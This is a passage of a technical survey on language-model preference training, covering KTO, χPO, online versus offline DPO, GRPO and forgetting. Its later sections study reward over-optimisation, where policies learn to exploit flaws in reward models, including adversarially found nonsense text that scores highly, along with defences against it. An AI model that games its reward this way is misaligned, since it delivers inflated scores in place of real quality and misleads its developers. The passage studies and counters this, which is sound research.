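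Removing the reference also saves memory, although according to *SimPO*, DPO can match this by computing the reference probabilities separately. But no part of the loss now refers to the starting model. The loss on a unanimous pair still has no finite minimum, because the rejected response's average log-probability can fall without limit. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

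Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in *KTO* (2024), addresses the need for pairs. Each response has only a label, desirable or undesirable, which is the form that a thumbs-up button produces. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1 - \sigma(\pm g))\big], \qquad g = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

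with a plus sign for desirable responses and a minus sign for undesirable ones. The weight $w(y)$ lets developers compensate for having many more labels of one kind. The KL term serves as a baseline, an idea from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. If a response has an implicit reward of 1.0 and the baseline is 0.4, then $g = 0.6$ and the unweighted loss is 0.35 for a desirable response and 0.65 for an undesirable one.

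KTO also gives little weight to its worst errors, unlike DPO. With the baseline held fixed, its gradient is proportional to $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)$, which is largest at $g = 0$ and small at both extremes. A desirable response at $g = -5$ gets a weight of 0.007, whereas DPO gives a weight of 0.993 to a pair that is equally wrong. This limits the influence of mislabelled examples, but also of correctly labelled examples that are hard for the model. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, uses KTO partly because it tolerates unbalanced labels. Razin and colleagues' theory does not cover KTO, and they left open whether KTO suffers from displacement.

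### χPO's stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, address the coverage problem directly. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces each $\log z$ in DPO's margin, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $z + \log z$, and clips the resulting difference. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty:

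$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The new term grows with the ratio itself, so it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL optimum can make a response about 22,000 times more likely than it is under the reference. The combined penalty limits this to roughly 11 times. For the original A, B and C at $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal probabilities under the combined penalty are about 0.03, 0.45 and 0.52, compared with 0.0003, 0.02 and 0.98 under the KL penalty alone.

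The chi-squared divergence is useful here because it limits how much a fitted reward's error can grow away from the reference policy. If the reward's typical error on pairs from the reference is $\epsilon$, its average error when one response comes from another policy is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}}$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the divergence of that policy from the reference. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound.

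Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safe response that the reference gives half the time and two rare responses that it gives with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, and the rare ones have rewards of 1 and 0. There is a reasonable chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, with $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would give the bad response a probability of 60% and reduce the safe one from 50% to 40%, while χPO would give the bad response 3% and raise the safe one to 93%. DPO's result is also likelihood displacement, but it is caused by missing data rather than similar responses.

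Their main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi'} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C_{\pi'} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\left[\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $V$ is a bound on the differences between implicit rewards. $C_{\pi'}$ measures how well the data cover $\pi'$. A policy that doubles the probability of the better half of the reference's responses has $C_{\pi'} = 2$. χPO is therefore guaranteed to compete with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

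The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry with bounded rewards, that the pairs come from the reference policy, that the model can represent the optimum under the combined penalty, and that training minimises the loss exactly. The best $\beta$ depends on $C_{\pi'}$, but developers don't know $C_{\pi'}$, so the bound grows with $C_{\pi'}$ instead of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 for $R = 1$ and 22,000 for $R = 5$. χPO therefore relaxes DPO's requirement that the data cover everything, but keeps its other two premises.

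This kind of guarantee requires the Bradley–Terry assumption. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues construct two problems that no algorithm can distinguish with any number of preference pairs, even though the data cover the best policy well. They also prove that, for general models, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO does not give the same protection as χPO, although Razin and colleagues found that such a term helped in practice.

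The experiments are small. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The win rates, averaged over three seeds, were:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or $\beta$ is too small. Part of that advantage is expected, because the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies did stay closer to the reference. The results are good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO.

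## Online and offline training data

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO and GRPO train on responses sampled from a recent copy of the model. The methods therefore differ in both loss and data, so when PPO or GRPO outperforms DPO, the difference in data may be the reason.

In 2024, researchers disagreed about why online training worked better than offline training. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on dialogue and programming tasks, and that DPO did worse when its training responses differed from what the model would write. Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that online training did better with several different losses, which suggested that the advantage came from the data rather than the loss. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues credited both fresh samples from the model and losses that make bad responses less likely. DPO's loss already does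 this, so on their account DPO mainly lacks fresh samples.

### Changing the data but not the loss

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this by running DPO on fresh samples. In their set-up, one copy of the model learns while another generates responses, and the trainer copies the learner's weights to the generator after every $s$ updates. Training is online at $s = 1$, where the generator always has the latest weights, and offline at $s = \infty$, where every response comes from the starting model. They call anything in between semi-online. They ran GRPO only at $s = 1$.

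All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the mathematics task, a verifier checked answers to NuminaMath problems, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random wrong one. The chat task used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses, and each DPO pair combined the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

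The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and results on two chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are length-adjusted win rates judged by GPT-4-1106, and the Arena-Hard results are scores judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
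| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving DPO from offline to online raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 29.9 points. Replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered the win rate by 7.9 points but raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.9, so neither loss was consistently better. The standard errors on Math500, between 1.1 and 1.6 points, are too large to rank the four methods that used newer samples, but all four clearly beat offline DPO.

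The samples did not have to be completely fresh. In mathematics, 100 updates between synchronisations ($s = 100$) worked as well as one. In chat, $s = 100$ was unstable, which is less surprising because 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts. The Arena-Hard score also fell from 50.4 online to 43.0 at $s = 10$, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried changing the loss in the mathematics task. Pairing every correct response with every wrong one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response did not help either. They attribute this last result to preferred responses losing little probability even without the term, so likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in these runs.

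The comparison between offline and online DPO is a good test of how much stale samples matter, because the starting model generated the offline responses and the same verifier or reward model judged both sets. The experiment does not measure the further disadvantages a public preference dataset may have, such as responses from other models or less consistent labels.

Some of the DPO runs also reset the reference policy at each synchronisation. Resetting lets the policy move farther from its starting point, so part of the online advantage could come from a looser constraint. In the mathematics task, online DPO was more likely to collapse without the resets, producing very short responses and lower rewards.

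Lanchantin and colleagues also did not test PPO or run GRPO on old samples. They left out offline GRPO because they saw no theoretical justification for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* offers one, arguing that such methods can use old data if developers regularise the updates and control which data the model sees. The experiment shows that fresh samples can close the gap without changing the loss, but not how well GRPO's loss would work without them. It also covers only one starting model.

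### How fresh samples improve coverage

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time. About 2% of random pairs of its answers include that one, so a fixed dataset of such pairs contains little information about it. If one round of training raises that answer's probability to 20%, 36% of the next round's pairs include it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call this effect coverage improvement and prove that it can greatly speed up learning.

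Their theorem concerns a simple version of online DPO. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs, a labeller chooses between the responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and training minimises the DPO loss on the new pairs with the original reference. The target is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If $r_k$ is the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, then with high probability, and leaving out logarithmic terms, the distance is at most

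$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{c\, C(r_k)}{n}}$$

where $c$ collects the constants. $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. It measures how much more the target's responses vary, in the features the model uses, than the responses available for training. It equals 1 at the target and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$ away from it.

Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the policy starts at a distance of 4, and the batches are just large enough for the first to reduce the distance to 1. If all the data come from the starting policy, $C$ stays at its initial value of about 2,981, and more data help only by increasing $n$.

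| Batches | Distance with online data | Distance with offline data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Offline training would need about 2,700 batches to match three online ones. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the starting policy's pairs can avoid this slow rate. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target from a distance $R$, the offline learner needs a number of pairs proportional to $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$. The online learner needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, so poor initial coverage increases its data requirement far less. Its first batch must still be large enough to contain some useful comparisons, so a model that almost never produces a good answer gains little from training on its own samples.

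Some online methods do not improve coverage. In Huang and colleagues' theorem on plain REINFORCE, the best response becomes exponentially rarer even though all the data are fresh. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result because they assume that each round fits the DPO loss exactly, whereas REINFORCE's updates favour responses the policy already samples often. Kim and colleagues also assume softmax linear policies, a target the model can represent, and Bradley–Terry preferences. For other preferences, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes an optimum that depends on how the pairs were sampled, so the target could move as the policy changes.

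Their experiments support the prediction and keep the reference fixed, which removes the main confound in Lanchantin and colleagues' design. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, either with new pairs in each of five rounds or with five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the online version did much better, while the offline version stopped improving early and then got worse. In a chat task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.0% to 45.4% after three online rounds and to 41.3% after three offline passes. This gap of about 4 points is smaller than the 30 points that Lanchantin and colleagues found. Less frequent sampling and the fixed reference could both contribute to the smaller gap, but the data and the reward model also differ.

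Kim and colleagues advise against resetting the reference, because the reward's effect accumulates over rounds until the policy gives only one answer to each prompt. They tested REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward and resets its reference every round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% in the fifth, while a version that corrects for the accumulation reached 44.1% and was still improving. These differences are small, and resets may do less harm in mathematics, where a model can give the same correct answer every time without losing accuracy.

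The paper also proves that a suitable mixture of old and new data can remove the dependence on initial coverage. Two rounds are enough when half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover every direction in the model's features. The paper does not test this sampler on language models, but the proof suggests that offline data are a problem when they cover the target poorly, not simply because they are old.

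### Whether GRPO and DPO are equivalent

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is an online form of DPO, since both raise the probability of good responses relative to bad ones. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, state a precise version of this claim, assuming rewards of 0 or 1, updates on whole responses and no clipping. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of a correct and a wrong response. GRPO's update is the average of $s_+ - s_-$ over all such pairs in the group, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DPO's update averages the same differences, but gives each pair a positive weight of $\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is DPO's margin. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same pairwise form of GRPO.

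GRPO gives every pair in a group equal weight, while DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well. Such differences in weighting can change the direction of the update. Suppose one pair moves two of the model's parameters by $(1, 0)$ and another moves them by $(-1, 1)$. Counting the first pair twice gives a total of $(1, 1)$, while counting the second twice gives $(-1, 2)$, so the first parameter increases in one case and decreases in the other.

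Truong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO follows GRPO's direction while avoiding repeated sampling. The theorem does not establish this, and their method generates four new attempts per prompt from the current policy. Their results show that shared differences do not guarantee similar performance. DPO applied to whole attempts scored below Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents, on all four benchmarks they compared, including 61.5% against 77.2% on 2Wiki, a question-answering test. Their method scored above Flow-GRPO on all four only after they added comparisons between individual steps and gave more weight to hard pairs.

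*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a counterexample to full equivalence. Four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If a group contains only the first two, the standard deviation of its rewards is 0.2, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, a difference of 2. If the group contains all four, the standard deviation is about 0.44, and the advantages of the same two responses differ by 0.91. DPO's loss for a pair does not depend on the other responses in the dataset.

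The counterexample uses graded rewards, but the same thing happens with correct-or-wrong rewards. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong response is 2 in a group of eight with four correct, and 2.31 in a group of eight with two correct. Gaikwad places RLOO in the same category as GRPO, but RLOO's difference depends only on the two rewards and the group size, not on the other responses.

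DPO and GRPO are still equivalent in a narrower sense. When the policy and the reference are identical, $h$ is zero for every pair, so DPO also gives all pairs the same weight. For a single prompt, its expected update then points in the same direction as that of GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty, although the two methods still weight prompts differently. If online DPO resets its reference to the current policy before every update, $h$ is always zero when the trainer computes the gradient, so this equivalence holds throughout training and DPO's reference constraint has no effect. This may help explain why online DPO and GRPO scored so similarly in mathematics. In the chat task, GRPO used the size of each reward while DPO used only the ranking, so their results could differ more.

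In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO sometimes barely raises the probability of correct responses, or even lowers it. They compare this with the likelihood displacement already known from DPO.

Wu and colleagues tested their view by running GRPO with groups of two, the smallest size that allows a comparison. With the same prompts but one-eighth as many responses, groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16 in 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, groups of two produced 85% of the larger groups' improvement on MATH-500 and 54% on AIME 2025.

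Groups of two are clearly efficient, but their success is weak evidence that GRPO is a form of DPO. Small groups should also work under the ordinary account of group baselines, since GRPO with groups of two still maximises the average success rate. Both versions used fresh samples, so the experiment did not test DPO's usual offline data.

### On-policy training and forgetting

Fresh samples may also affect what a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared GRPO without a KL penalty with supervised fine-tuning on external answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Across dozens of settings, they compared how well models with equal skill on the new task kept their earlier abilities. GRPO left performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised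 fine-tuning reduced it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-recognition task. In the small task, a network learned to label images of even digits with any even digit, and images of odd digits with any odd digit. Supervised training on one arbitrary set of correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused less. Training on fresh samples is therefore not the only way to stay close to the starting model.

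Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning reweighting answers the model already gives. In the example with answers A, B and C, where B and C are correct, discarding A and rescaling the other probabilities gives a policy with a reverse KL of 0.92 from the reference. Supervised training on a dataset that always answers C would also reach perfect accuracy, but with a reverse KL of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients reach the perfectly accurate policy closest to the reference under certain conditions, including rewards of 0 or 1 and a convex set of possible policies.

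This theorem does not fully explain their measurements. It concerns minimising the reverse KL, but the forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting, although the two were almost equally good in the small task. In the example, the forward KL is infinite because the new policy never gives A. Real training can also miss the closest solution, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task, where that solution would have kept both numbers.

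A concurrent paper by Lai and colleagues instead credits reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to its use of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two explanations on the science questions with four methods:

| | Learns from wrong answers | Learns only from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | GRPO: little forgetting | REINFORCE on correct answers: little forgetting |
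| External answers | SimPO: more forgetting | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting |

The source of the answers caused the difference, which contradicts Lai and colleagues' explanation, at least on this task. The test is weaker evidence about DPO, because SimPO has no reference policy and its training responses came from outside the model. Kim and colleagues' chat experiment is closer to ordinary DPO because it used a fixed reference policy and offline responses from the starting model. Offline training did not cause noticeable forgetting in that experiment, where MMLU accuracy was 66.8% before training and 67.1% after either online or offline DPO.

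A model can also lose abilities during online training. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together brought accuracy to 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from mathematics alone, and raised the Arena-Hard score from 50.4 to 57.1.

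## Over-optimisation of the reward

Fresh samples keep the training data relevant, but they do not correct errors in the reward used to score them. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it, and a policy optimised strongly enough for high scores will learn to produce overrated responses. Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers also call this reward hacking, especially when the model exploits a particular flaw.

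In the A, B, C example, suppose that C's reward of 2 is an error and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The average true reward then equals the probability of B.

| | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2.18 |

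The true reward peaks at a $\beta$ of about 1.12, where A and C are equally likely. Each policy listed below the reference is the exact optimum for its $\beta$, so a better optimiser would reach the bad ones more reliably. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect when the true reward starts to fall.

### Proxy and gold rewards

Plotting such a curve for a real model requires the true reward at many points in training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used scores from a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and called these scores the gold reward. They labelled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter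 policy against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and on the proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the first one passed a real test. They chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL of about 6, and it still fitted when they went on to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL of about 10. The second cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

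Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. It returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times the peak distance, where the KL is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning therefore loses its gains more slowly per unit of KL, but it also uses far more KL to make them, so the same KL does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The two gold curves looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward instead of KL.

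Larger proxy reward models and more preference data led to higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, which had more room to improve, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of several strengths, the gold reward still depended only on the KL divergence the policy reached. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run early. But it raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they tested only one policy size and one reward model size.

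The same thing happens in the three-response example, where all the optima lie on one curve and $\beta$ selects a point on it. A penalty used this way is useful only to a developer who has another way to find the peak.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of $\beta$. SLiC's loss drops to zero once the margin between two responses is large enough. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

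For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When $\beta$ was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest models moved farthest from the reference and declined almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$, and at the largest size it showed little or no over-optimisation, which is consistent with its bounded target.

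Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues also tried penalising length, a common target of exploitation, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. Likelihood displacement was not a reliable sign of over-optimisation either, because win rates first rose and then fell as the preferred responses lost probability.

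Their explanation is DPO's coverage problem, in which a limited set of pairs leaves the policy free to favour responses that no annotator saw. An RLHF policy reaches a reward model's errors by sampling new responses and having them scored, but a DPO policy can drift towards bad responses that were never scored.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty did not help in Gao and colleagues' set-up. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards it cannot help at any strength. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

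The argument assumes that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and that this error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. This means that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The argument also assumes that the true reward is light-tailed, so its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks at least exponentially.

Now take a policy that copies the reference except that it gives responses scoring above $t$ a total probability of $10/t$. These responses add about 10 to the average score, whatever the value of $t$. If the reference gives them a probability of $p_t$, the divergence is roughly

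$$\frac{10}{t} \log \frac{10/t}{p_t}$$

The table compares a heavy tail with an exponential one.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of a score above $t$ | KL if $p_t = t^{-3}$ | KL if $p_t = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, adding 10 to the average reward always requires a divergence of about 10. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero, whether the target is 10 or 10,000. In the formula for the optimal policy, $Z$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. This average is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

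A language model can represent this policy because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. But when the divergence is tiny, the light-tailed true reward can change only slightly. The policy therefore gets an enormous proxy reward while being no better than the reference, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues accept that training may not find them. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's score of 0 or 1, rules them out because it cannot have a heavy tail. The argument therefore applies to learned reward models and other unbounded scores.

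Measurements mostly suggest that those scores are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. A smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. But Llama was so unlikely to generate it that producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

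Their search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that scores from open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also describe TOMPA, a later attack that finds nonsense text with abnormally high scores. Light tails on typical responses are therefore weak evidence about the responses that optimisation will favour.

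A reward can also be over-optimised when its error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is unbounded, and it and the error are light-tailed and independent, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This contradicts the curves Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent in real reward models. They are not independent in the three-response example either, where all rewards are bounded but the one large error falls on a worthless response. Gao and colleagues point out that if the error were independent, normally distributed noise, part of every proxy gain would be illusory, but the gold reward would never fall.

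Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy-tailed rewards by creating them artificially. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using scores from a small reward model. They raised the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. With a KL penalty, the gold reward from a stronger model rose and then collapsed. The gold reward levelled off with penalties based on Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalise large probability ratios more heavily.

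This supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it arises with ordinary rewards. All the penalties used $\beta = 1$, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL for the same policy, so part of the stability may come from a stronger constraint. Like χPO's chi-squared penalty, which belongs to the same family, the order-2 version is appealing because its optimum grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

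### Resets, gradient regularisation and pessimism

The KL penalty uses distance from the reference policy as a proxy for the reward model's unreliability. Several newer methods try to address that unreliability more directly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) work from the premise that flaws often create narrow peaks in the reward. For example, an odd format might get an undeserved high score from a judge, but lose it when the text changes slightly. They therefore look for policies where the reward is flat, so that small changes to the weights hardly affect it.

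They first found this effect in reference resets. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provided both the preference labels and the gold reward. The table shows how often this model scored each policy's summaries above the reference summaries.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
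| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resetting the reference policy leads to the same optimum as a weaker penalty, but no fixed value of $\beta$ matched resets on Pythia 1B. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to training that continues after the reward has stopped rising. During that time, the gradient shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Resets also take many more updates, so longer training could explain some of the gain. Resetting the reference in DPO made little difference.

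Gradient regularisation pursues flat regions explicitly by changing the objective to

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The code estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time, after a small step. In one set-up this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a smooth true reward, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The method would also not detect a flaw that is broad and flat.

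Another approach is to distrust individual updates, whose direction depends on the sign of the advantage. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip that sign. If $h_i$ is the reward model's internal summary of response $i$ and $\bar h$ is the group average, the answer is

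$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\|h_i - \bar h\|}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_i$. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, but one lies at a distance of 1 from the group average and the other at a distance of 5. Their values of $\Delta_i$ are 0.5 and 0.1, so with $\epsilon = 0.08$ their multipliers are 0.84 and 0.20. The more distant response counts for less because its high score depends more on the exact weights of the reward model. The multiplier is negative when $\Delta_i$ is below $\epsilon$, which reverses the update for that response.

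On the summarisation task, ordinary Dr. GRPO with $\beta = 0.01$ reached its highest gold reward at a KL divergence of about 100. The gold reward then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising, and the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing. With the same $\beta$, SignCert-PO kept that accuracy near 60% and finished with a higher gold reward than Dr. GRPO's peak, so even ideally timed early stopping would not have let Dr. GRPO match it. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on 116,000 preference pairs and shrank with more data.

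An older defence is to train several reward models and mistrust responses on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common versions from one formula:

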